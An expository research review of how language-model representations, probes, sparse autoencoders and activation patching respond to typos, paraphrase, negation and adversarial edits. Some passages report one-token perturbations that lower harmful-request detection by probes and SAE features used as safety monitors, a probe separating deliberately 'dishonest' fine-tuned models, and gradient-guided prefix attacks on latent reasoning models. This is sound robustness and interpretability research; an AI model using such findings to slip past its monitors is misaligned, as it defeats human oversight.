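Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small network to stabilise its sentence vectors. CDAE stands for contrastive denoising autoencoder. Training works as follows:

1. Take a sentence and alter 70% of its content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) by deleting them, masking them or replacing them with random dictionary synonyms.
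2. Compute mean-pooled BERT vectors for the original and the altered sentence, with 768 coordinates each.
3. Pass both vectors through an encoder that reduces them to 128 coordinates, giving z for the original and z′ for the altered version.
4. Adjust the encoder so that each z is close to its own z′ and far from those of the other sentences in a batch of 512.
5. Train a decoder, together with the encoder, to recover the original BERT vector from either z or z′.

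The fourth step uses a contrastive loss. For sentence i, in one direction, it is

−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/0.07) ]

where the sum runs over all the altered sentences in the batch. The fifth step helps to stop the encoder from discarding everything except what it needs to match the pairs.

CDAE's advantage over the other models was largest when sentences were heavily damaged. Heydari and colleagues altered 3,000 test sentences and used each altered version to search for its original. When they deleted 90% of the content words, CDAE found the right sentence 47% of the time, compared with about 13% for SimCSE, the next best model. When they masked 90% of the words, the figures were 66% and 16%. The gap was smaller for synonyms, at about 90% and 84%, and all the models were nearly perfect when synonyms replaced up to about 30% of the content words. Ordinary paraphrasing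 is closer to this limited synonym replacement than to deleting most of a sentence.

Neither the training nor the evaluation included lexical distractors. The other sentences in a batch mostly describe different scenes, so they are easy to tell apart. If a sentence has a cosine of 0.9 with its altered version and 0.2 with each of the other 511, the loss is only about 0.02, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. A single distractor with a cosine of 0.9 would raise the loss to about 0.70. Heydari and colleagues took their sentences from SNLI, a dataset that includes sentence pairs labeled as contradictions, but they discarded those labels.

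Some of the training changes may merge different meanings. Standard grammatical taggers class "not" as an adverb, so unless the software makes an exception, deleting content words can remove a negation and train the encoder to match a statement with its denial. Random synonym replacement can also use the wrong sense of a word, such as replacing "nurse" with "nanny". Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that strong changes may alter the meaning, and say their results measure stability, not preserved meaning. They also leave open whether the more stable vectors help in practical tasks. Comparing success rates on SugarCrepe++ before and after applying the encoder would show whether the more stable vectors lose distinctions that BERT's original vectors make.

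## Probes and sparse autoencoders on reworded and perturbed text

Tests on triplets compare whole vectors, but many uses of a representation depend on only one property of the text. Fact-checking, for example, depends on whether a statement is true. Rewording the statement could move its vector a long way without affecting the part that encodes its truth, or move it only slightly and destroy that part.

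### Reading one property from a vector

A linear probe computes a score from a representation h:

score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that statements with the property score high and the others score low. The vector w is the probe's direction. As with the two-number layer discussed earlier, movement at right angles to w does not change the score. The token-identity probes of Rizwan and colleagues work on the same principle, but they select from all the tokens in a vocabulary.

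Researchers usually report a probe's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), called AUROC in the tests on unfamiliar images. For a truth probe, the AUC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

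AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If rewording adds 5 to every score, the AUC is still 0.75, but a monitor that labels a statement "true" when its score is above 0 now labels all four statements "true". A probe with a fixed threshold can therefore fail on reworded text even when its AUC is high.

### Keeping the probe or training a new one

Researchers can test a probe on reworded text in two ways. In a transfer test, they train the probe on the original wording and apply it unchanged to the rewording, to see whether the same direction still carries the property. In a retraining test, they train a new probe on some reworded statements and test it on others, to see whether the property is still separable at all.

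Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and rewording moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the original statements, with w = (1, 0), gives every reworded statement the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. A probe trained on the reworded statements, with w = (0, 1), separates them perfectly. If rewording instead moved all the statements to the same point, neither probe could separate true from false.

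Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, argue for retraining the probe because a failed transfer may only reveal a weakness in the probe, when the aim is to learn about the language model. This is a good reason to run the retraining test, but the transfer test is still informative because the model's later layers, like the transferred probe, have fixed weights. If rewording moves the information to a new direction, a retrained probe can find it, but the later layers may not be able to use it.

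### Truth probes on altered text

Haller's team tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo-2 families on four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three are question sets, and the team joined each question to a correct or incorrect answer. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

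They altered the text in five ways:

- They made between one and five random character errors.
- They inserted stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- They changed the word order to imitate Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They translated the text into French and Spanish by machine.
- They negated it.

For each version, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the final token's representation. They chose the layer that worked best on the original text and kept it for the altered versions. A third method, P(True), requires no training. It prompts the model to say whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

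To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(uᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here uᵢ is the i-th of N tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Text that is harder for the model to predict has a higher perplexity.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on Llama 3.1 8B. As perplexity rose, AUC fell, with a slope of −0.46 for the linear probe, −0.43 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). The table gives the neural network's slopes for six of the models, with standard errors.

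| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | −0.44 ± 0.14 | −0.17 ± 0.21 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 ± 0.08 | −0.75 ± 0.17 | −0.73 ± 0.15 | −1.30 ± 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
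| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −0.63 ± 0.29 | −0.50 ± 0.30 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |

The slopes are hard to convert into lost AUC. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope is a correlation and can't go below −1, as some of these do. They must have scaled the slopes in some other way. The signs and rough ranking are easier to interpret than the sizes.

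The decline is clear in the Llama and OLMo models but not in Gemma-3, where most of the slopes are within about one standard error of zero. A flat slope can mean either that the representation is robust or that the probe never worked. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, since its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59 and had little room to fall. For Gemma-3 4B, the linear probe's slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. A working probe's AUC would probably vary slightly as typing errors accumulate, so these probes may have been performing near chance throughout.

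Llama 3.1 70B has the steepest slopes in the table, but this may not mean that larger models have more fragile knowledge. On True-False, its P(True) slope was −0.37, shallower than the 8B model's −0.64, so the model's own judgements became more stable with size while the probes became less stable. The choice of layers may explain part of this. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth-from-last and last layers. These span the second half of the 8B model's 32 layers, but in the 70B model's 80 layers they include none between layer 28 and the last eight.

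Representations were no more robust for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. When the team kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, AUC was higher throughout but fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) studies the same issue on a larger scale, with 16 models and 76,766 queries about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, or about 17 queries for each. It proposes separate measures of whether an item stays identifiable and whether the items keep their organisation, which is similar to the earlier distinction between movement and arrangement.

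### Negation

Negation is a different kind of change from the other four, because it turns a true statement into a false one. It left the AUC of both trained probes unchanged, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the representations are robust to it.

Retraining a probe on negated statements can't distinguish a representation that handles negation correctly from one that ignores it. If a model ignored the word "not" completely, an extreme case of excessive invariance, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would have the same representation, as would every other statement and its negation. The negated dataset would then contain the same vectors as the original with all the labels swapped, so a new probe would reverse its weights and reach the same AUC as before.

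Training a single probe on statements and their negations together would distinguish the two cases. If the model ignored "not", each vector would be labeled true once and false once, and no probe could do better than chance. P(True), which has no probe to retrain, got worse on negated statements.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ran a test of this combined kind, though with harmful and harmless claims about social groups instead of true and false facts. They used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. The method adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement, and the probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

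(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities sum to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.0025. Because the loss uses no labels, the probe can also learn some other property that differs between the two endings.

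One of their datasets has 625 pairs in which one statement negates the other. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the harmless ones, so a probe that only detected "not" would be right about 53% of the time. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

They measured whether the probe accepts both members of a pair, or rejects both, with a contradiction index:

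p(harmless, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(harmless, No) · p(harmful, No)

If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" for the harmless statement, and the reverse for the harmful one, the index is 0.18. If it assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" for both, the index is 0.82. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, replacing "not" with "ttt" worsened the index by 0.322 on average, so these models' representations reflect the meaning of "not" to some extent, not just the presence of an extra word.

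This evidence comes only from layers where the probe's accuracy was at least 62.5%. Sadiekh and colleagues excluded the rest, which made up almost half the layers of the larger models on the two main datasets.

They also describe their measures as robust to paraphrase, because the index differed by only 0.073 between the negation dataset and one with independently worded pairs. But the second dataset also contains some pairs made by negation, and they compared averages over different statements rather than comparing any statement with its own paraphrase.

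### Unfamiliar text or damaged text

Haller and colleagues attribute the falling AUC to unfamiliarity, so their argument depends on whether perplexity measures unfamiliarity well. They checked this with OLMo, whose training text is public. For each version of True-False, they counted how often its six-token sequences occur in that text. The logarithm of the average count correlated with perplexity at −0.69, so each accounts for about half the variance in the other. They repeated the main analysis with the counts in place of perplexity, and AUC again fell as the text became less familiar.

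This check supports perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity, but it doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes the decline. Random character errors make text less familiar and also destroy information. A few errors in a short statement about Laos and Vienna could make either name unreadable, so that no reader could tell whether the statement was true. Haller and colleagues did not have people judge the altered statements, so it is unclear how much of the decline a careful human reader would also show.

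Translation is a useful comparison because it changes nearly every word without damaging the spelling. It left perplexity about the same but lowered the AUC on True-False more than the changes in perplexity would predict. This is some of the study's best evidence that separability depends on wording, but it counts against perplexity as the explanation. Translation errors could account for part of the drop in AUC.

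Familiarity alone doesn't explain the differences between MMLU topics either. On Llama 3.1 8B, sociology and high-school US history had almost the same original AUC, at 0.80 and 0.81. The history questions had lower perplexity (6.3 compared with 16.0) but a much steeper slope (−1.80 compared with −0.57). They are also about ten times as long, because many include a passage, and the probe uses only the final token's representation.

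None of the five changes is an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues considered paraphrases a more natural test, but found it hard to automatically generate ones that preserve meaning and are unfamiliar enough. Their results show that separability often falls when text is noisy, oddly ordered or translated, but are weaker evidence about everyday rewording.

### A probe that fails on paraphrases

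In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used paraphrases in a transfer test. The study covers five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari made two copies of each model, fine-tuning an "honest" copy on correct answers and a "dishonest" copy on plausible but incorrect ones. Zolfaghari then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two copies' activations.

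On the original TruthfulQA questions, the probe's AUC was at least 0.9997 in every model. Zolfaghari then applied the probe's direction to 106 held-out questions, reworded by replacing individual words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the question into another language and back. AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59 in every case, close to chance.

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the surface wording of the questions. But the same kind of probe transferred almost perfectly to MMLU, which has different questions on different subjects. The probe's AUC was at least 0.993 in four of the five models and 0.91 in the smallest. It would be strange for a direction to work on entirely different questions but fail when a few words are replaced.

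The amount of rewording also made almost no difference to the AUCs. Within each model, the three AUCs differ by less than 0.02, although replacing a few words should disturb a question less than restructuring it. This suggests that something other than the rewording lowered all three.

One possible explanation is the fine-tuning itself. Zolfaghari used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a control experiment, two copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty were also almost perfectly distinguishable, with AUCs of about 0.99 to 1, so fine-tuning leaves an easily detected trace whatever the data. Zolfaghari found that the direction of this trace overlaps little with the honesty direction (mean cosine below 0.05), but removing it still made the probe's predictions worse.

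The fine-tuned copies in the paraphrase test may also have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiment, because Zolfaghari lost access to the original computing environment. If the probe relied partly on features of particular copies, changing the copies could make it fail even on the original wording. Zolfaghari doesn't report a score for the original wording of the 106 questions using the copies from the paraphrase test. Without that score, the fall from 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 can't be attributed to paraphrasing.

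The probe detects an unusual property, which is the difference between two deliberately altered models. The truth probes of Haller and colleagues instead separate true statements from false ones within a single model, so even a clean result showing that this probe fails would be weak evidence about theirs.

### Changing the question or the definition of truth

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested stability by rewording the question about each statement while keeping the statement itself the same. Their probe takes the representation of the statement alone and predicts how the model would answer if asked about it. They worded the question of whether a statement is true in three ways, with the answer options True/False, Valid/Invalid and Yes/No, and trained a separate probe for each.

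The probes' F1 scores measure how well they matched the model's own most likely answer, where 1 is a perfect match. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the three versions scored 0.94, 0.93 and 0.93, and their scores were similarly close at other layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores varied considerably with the answer options, mostly in early layers, but by the middle layer they were 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92.

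Valer and colleagues suggest that Gemma's middle layers represent truth more abstractly than its early ones. But the statement's vector is the same in all three versions, so the differences come from the answers the probes have to predict. If a model gives less regular answers to Valid/Invalid than to Yes/No, its probes will differ even though the representation hasn't changed. Similar scores don't show that the answers agree across versions either, because each probe is compared only with the model's answers to its own version of the question.

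Changing the language of the question sometimes had a larger effect. When the task was to identify the language of a sentence, asking in Italian instead of English lowered the middle-layer score from 0.98 to 0.90 in Llama and from 0.62 to 0.51 in Gemma.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe on each of sixteen models to separate true statements from all others. They then changed which statements counted as true, retrained the probe and measured how far its boundary moved. The relabeled statements were neither plainly true nor plainly false. Some were about entities the models had probably never encountered, and others came from well-known fiction.

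Changing the labels necessarily moves the boundary somewhat, so the comparison between the two groups is more informative than the movement itself. Relabelling the statements about unfamiliar entities moved the boundary further and reversed more judgements than relabelling the fictional statements, which formed tighter clusters. A revised version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), applies the same changes of definition to the models' own judgements to compare behaviour with representations.

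Dies and colleagues attribute stability more to familiarity than to linguistic form. They and Haller and colleagues varied different things, so their conclusions may not conflict, although they sound like opposites. Dies and colleagues did not reword any statement, and familiarity with an entity, such as a famous fictional character, differs from familiarity with a sequence of words.

### Sparse autoencoders

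A probe needs someone to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead tries to break a representation into many features at once, and researchers then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. It has two steps:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step turns the representation h into a much longer list z, in which the function φ sets almost all the entries to zero. The second step rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few nonzero entries. Training adjusts the weights so that ĥ stays close to h. Ideally, each active feature corresponds to a concept a person would recognise, such as medicine or complaint.

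Common choices of φ keep only the k largest values or only those above a threshold. With either, a small change in the values can change which features are active. Suppose φ keeps the two largest of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, so the first and second features are active. If the second value falls by 0.1 and the third rises by 0.1, the third feature becomes active in place of the second.

Li and colleagues measure such changes by the overlap between the k most active features of two texts. If I(x) is the set of these features for text x, then

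overlap(x, x′) = (number of features in both I(x) and I(x′)) / k

The distance between the two texts is 1 minus the overlap. If two of the five strongest features stay the same, the overlap is 0.4 and the distance is 0.6. This distance replaces R in the earlier searches for excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Each search may replace or add only one token. The sensitivity search minimizes the altered text's overlap with the original, and the invariance search maximizes its overlap with an unrelated text.

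### The effect of one token

Li and colleagues tested SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and short texts about art. To draw out the meaning of each text, they added the phrase "The previous sentence is about" after it and read the representation at the end of that phrase. For each SAE and dataset, they selected 200 pairs of unrelated texts whose features overlapped little (less than 30% in most models).

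Changing one token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. By this measure, the altered text was about as different from its original as many of the selected texts were from unrelated ones. When the search targeted an unrelated text instead, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. The search could also switch individual features on or off in more than 60% of attempts, and in about 90% of attempts to switch them off. It consistently failed only at switching on the features least active for the text, probably because many of them never activate for any input.

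Adversarial changes are worst cases, so Li and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. They had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap in active features with the original text was between 66% and 73%, so a single synonym typically replaced about 30% of them.

The synonyms never switched any of the individually selected features on or off. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the team had chosen the features with the highest or lowest activations for this test, and those are furthest from the threshold. The 30% that changed must have been other features, probably weaker ones.

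### Whether the activations or the meaning changed

Li and colleagues argue that the SAE is mainly at fault, because the language model's own activations hardly change. Their evidence comes from linear probes trained to detect a broad property of the texts in each dataset, such as whether a request is harmful or a headline is about business. After perturbation, the share of texts that the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

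This shows that the activations still carried that one property, but they may have changed substantially in other ways. A probe detects movement only along its own direction, and a representation with thousands of coordinates can move a long way in others. If it did, the SAE may have correctly registered the change. Comparing the distance between the original and altered activations with the distance between activations for unrelated texts would help to show whether the movement was large.

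Li and colleagues chose the perturbations to change the SAE's features, not to fool the probes. The share of harmful requests that the probes missed rose by at most 2.3 points, but this doesn't establish that a safety monitor should use probes instead of SAE features. A fair comparison would search for the most damaging token against each method separately.

The results also depend on how much one token can change the meaning. Li and colleagues assume that meaning is bi-Lipschitz in edit distance, but the constants can be too loose for this assumption to help. Their headlines are typically 5 to 10 tokens long, so one token can be a fifth of the text. Replacing "profits" with "losses" in a headline about a company keeps the topic but reverses the news. Some SAE features should therefore change, even though the output of the probe for business headlines should not.

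The search for overlap with an unrelated text relies less on this assumption. If a harmful request is 12 edits away from a harmless prompt, changing one token still leaves it at least 11 edits away. A paraphrase can also be many edits away and keep the same meaning, but the probes still classified most of the altered requests as harmful. The highest overlap with an unrelated text was only about 15 percentage points lower than the overlap between an original text and its synonym-substituted version. Texts with clearly different meanings can therefore share almost as many active features as near-equivalent ones, which is good evidence that the SAE's features are excessively invariant.

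The synonym test lacks a lexical distractor, though it doesn't rely on edit distance either. Li and colleagues could replace the same word with one that changes the meaning, such as "safe" with "dangerous" instead of "secure", and compare the overlaps. If both replacements preserved about 70% of the features, the features would be tracking wording more than meaning. If the replacement that changes the meaning preserved far fewer, the 30% lost to a synonym might be acceptable noise.

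## Whether a shifted representation explains a changed answer

Comparing those overlaps would show what the features respond to, but not whether the model uses them to produce its answer. Distances, cosines and CKA have the same limitation. Suppose rewording a question moves its representation a long way at layer 20, and the model's answer goes from right to wrong. The shift could have caused the error only if the later layers respond to the direction in which the vector moved.

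### Size and direction

Let the margin be the score of the correct answer minus the score of its closest rival, so the model is right when the margin is positive. If a perturbation shifts the representation at some layer by a small vector Δh, the margin changes by about

g · Δh

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the representation at that layer. Suppose the margin is 1 and g = (2, 0). A shift of (0, 10) leaves the answer unchanged, while a shift of (−0.6, 0), about a seventeenth of the size, lowers the margin to −0.2 and makes the answer wrong. The formula is only approximate when later layers are nonlinear.

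A random shift usually has little effect on the margin, as with random noise on pixels. Adversarial methods, including latent adversarial paraphrasing, instead search for shifts that line up with g. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), vectors trained to change a model's answers to syllogisms changed the margin far more than random vectors of the same length when placed in front of the prompt.

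A correlation between how far a representation moves and how often the model errs doesn't show that the movement causes the errors. A confusing rewording could move the representation a long way in directions that don't affect the answer, and separately mislead the model through a small shift in a direction that does. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports evidence that small differences can change a model's predictions. Final-layer representations looked similar in two contexts, but copying the representation from one context into the other still moved the model's predictions towards those of the first.

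### Activation patching

Copying activations in this way is the standard test of whether a shift matters. For a perturbed input, activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed input, but overwrite the activations at a chosen layer and token position with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and see whether the original answer returns.

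*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses pairs of sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", each followed by a passive version with a blank for the subject. If copying one activation from the run on the first sentence into the run on the second makes the model fill the blank with "linguist", that activation carries the subject's identity. The patch works at the subject word in early layers and at the final token in later layers. A patch can therefore fail at a layer only because the information is at another position.

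Partial effects need a score. Let M be the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the right one. *Logical Judgments* measures the share of the change that a patch removes:

R = (M_perturbed − M_patched) / (M_perturbed − M_original)

If M is −2 for the original input, 1 for the perturbed one and −1 after patching, R is 2/3.

Some patches succeed trivially. Replacing every token's vector at any one layer makes the next-token prediction identical to the original one, so a patch is informative only if it replaces just part of the state. Replacing the final token's vector at the last layer has nearly the same effect as replacing them all, so *Logical Judgments* leaves that layer out.

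Patching also needs controls. An identity patch replaces the activations at all layers and should restore the original answer almost every time. If it doesn't, the procedure is unreliable. A random patch inserts noise. If it also restores some answers, part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. For example, if a real patch restores 60% of answers, a random patch 20% and an identity patch 90%, the real patch improves on the random one by 40 percentage points out of a possible 70. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) adds a control that tests whether any activation from a correct run would work, or only one from the same prompt.

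Even a controlled patch can create a state that the model would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that common interventions often push representations outside their natural range. Some of these departures are harmless, but others might trigger computations that no ordinary input would.

The result of a patching test also depends on which layers are compared. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests whether the layers that an added instruction changes most, according to CKA, are the ones that change the output. It patches the five layers with the lowest CKA and the five with the highest, using activations from a run without the instruction. A model passes if patching the low-CKA layers has the larger effect on how much of its output looks like code. But the two runs barely differ in the high-CKA layers, so copying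 activations there can't change much, and this biases the test toward the low-CKA layers.

### Where typos show and where patches help

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) tested layer by layer whether a shifted representation explains a changed answer. They added typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, changed capitals, speech-like misspellings and homophones to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then compared the layers where the representation shifted most, those where patching restored the answer, and those where extra training could repair the damage.

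Layer-wise representation divergence (LRD) measures movement as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the mean-pooled vectors of the clean and perturbed text at a given layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, LRD started large and fell by 21–60% by the last layer. In Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth, except for homophones, where it fell by 35–40%.

The build-up was stronger in larger models. The ratio of divergence in the deepest third of the layers to divergence in the shallowest third was 1.59, 2.90 and 4.10 in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It was 2.08 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 5.29 in one with 8 billion, though the two Llama models come from different releases. The ratio describes where divergence occurs within a model, so it doesn't show that larger models make more errors.

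Divergence poorly predicted which model would fail more often. Under three further kinds of typing error, Llama-3's last-layer representation moved four to five times as far as Phi-3.5's. Yet Llama-3 solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved without the typos, compared with 60–72% for Phi-3.5. Within Phi-3.5, divergence in the first half of the network barely differed between the problems it failed once typos were added and those it still solved. In the last few layers, the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation for most kinds of error.

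Restoring the clean state by patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3. Labiosa and colleagues found that patching tended to help least at the layers that diverged most, with rank correlations between divergence and patching recovery of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3.

Only these two of the five models met the requirement that an identity patch restore at least 80% of answers. The correlation was also negative in Mistral, at −0.75, but it was 0.39 in Gemma and 0.03 in Qwen2.5-7B. In a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the identity patch restored 85% of answers, which met the requirement, although a random patch restored 20.5%. Single-layer patches in this model restored about 73% on average in the first third of the network, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last. The patches clearly help, but they help almost equally in the first and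 middle thirds.

Neighbouring layers have similar values, so each correlation across a model's roughly 32 layers is based on only about 3 to 5 independent observations. Two curves that trend in opposite directions with depth will always have a strong negative correlation, whatever causes the trends.

One of those trends, the fall in recovery with depth, could come from the patching method itself, even if no particular layer is responsible for the error. While writing out a solution, the model attends at every layer to stored vectors for the prompt. Restoring the prompt's vectors at one layer also cleans the stored vectors at later layers, but those at earlier layers still come from the text with typos. A patch at layer 1 leaves almost none of these corrupted vectors in place, while a patch at layer 30 leaves nearly all of them.

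Phi-3.5's correlation of −0.88 is harder to understand, because its divergence and patching recovery are both reportedly high in early layers. The correlation could still be this negative if divergence drops just after the input and then rises slowly, since a rank correlation ignores the size of the initial spike. But it would then depend on small differences between later layers.

Patching can also recover the answer at a layer that did not cause the error. Typos enter at the input, so restoring an early state removes their effect near the source. Successful patching at layer 1 therefore shows only that the answer can still be recovered there.

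### Repairs that make things worse

Labiosa and colleagues next trained LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) on problems containing typos, paired with correct solutions. Each adapter covered about five consecutive layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on perturbed problems, in percentage points, for the three models with usable results. Qwen2.5-7B has fewer layers, so some of its layer ranges differ.

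| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Most of the adapters did harm, though the deepest ones did the least. Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to what they call cascade disruption. A patch restores the exact clean state for one input, whereas an adapter applies a learned correction to every input, including clean ones. Any change an adapter makes in an early layer also passes through all the later layers. They confirmed that adapters changed how clean text was processed from their own layers onwards, and that the earliest adapters changed it the most in total.

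That can't be the whole explanation, because adapters did worst in the middle layers, not the earliest ones. The table also doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the layers flagged by the diagnostics are the most damaging. Patching flagged layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5, where adapters lowered the score by only about a point. Divergence flagged the deepest layers in Llama-3, where adapters did best. The results are better evidence that neither measure reliably finds a good place for a repair. On MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, nearly all the effects were close to zero.

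In an earlier version of the experiment, Labiosa and colleagues added a stability loss to the training, equal to 1 minus the cosine between the adapted model's representation and the original model's. In a direct comparison with a limit of 512 tokens per solution, adding this loss reduced accuracy by between 1.2 and 3.9 points. The loss had seemed to help in a test that cut off every solution after 100 tokens, where an adapter trained with it at layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. But that test counted unfinished solutions as blank, which favoured any training that made solutions shorter. With the 512-token limit, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

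### Rewording a request to count

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small Llama and Qwen models how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Venkatesh traced this error with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to show which number ranks highest at that point. With the original wording, the top-ranked number was 10 at the input to layer 26 and 14 after that layer's MLP.

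Four rewordings of the instruction gave different results.

| Wording | Number entering layer 26 | Number after its MLP | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Rewording changed the number reaching layer 26 in three of the four cases, but that number doesn't determine the answer. It was 10 in both the original and the "how many" version, yet only the original ended with 14. The underlying vectors must differ in ways the lens doesn't show, because identical vectors at every token would lead to identical answers. The MLP raised the score of the wrong answer relative to the right one in both versions, by 1.75 in the original and 1.06 in the "how many" version.

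Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made this model count correctly, and the MLP then pushed towards the right answer instead. The same separators did not help two of the smaller models. Replacing the MLP's output with its average over lists of distinct words changed the answer from 14 to 11, while setting the output to zero left the answer at 14. The MLP therefore contributes to the error, but removing it doesn't restore the correct count.

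Venkatesh argues that the model represents the correct count but fails to carry it through to its answer, because linear probes could predict the count accurately at every layer after the input. But in these lists the count rises exactly with the length of the text, so the probes may have relied on length instead. Mixing varying numbers of other words into the lists would separate count from length.

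*Represented but misread* (2026) tests a similar idea by patching between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2. On the study's outcome measure, the base version scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned version −0.50. Copying the fine-tuned version's vectors for the text into the base version left the score between −0.17 and −0.05 at every layer tested. At layer 12, copying the vectors for the tokens after the text moved the score to −0.50. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how OLMo 2 used the text rather than how it represented it. In a second model, Apertus, the text's own vectors did contribute in the lower layers.

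### Models that reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models replace most of their written reasoning with a few vectors, called latent tokens, computed before the answer. This makes it easy to swap the reasoning while keeping the question fixed. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five text models by placing a few tokens, chosen by a gradient-guided search, in front of mathematics problems. They then exchanged latent tokens between the clean and attacked versions of the problems.

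The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for each combination. The second column is the cosine between clean and attacked latent tokens.

| Model | Cosine | Clean question, clean latents | Clean question, attacked latents | Attacked question, attacked latents | Attacked question, clean latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 0.76 | 56.0% | 33.0% | 2.7% | 25.7% |
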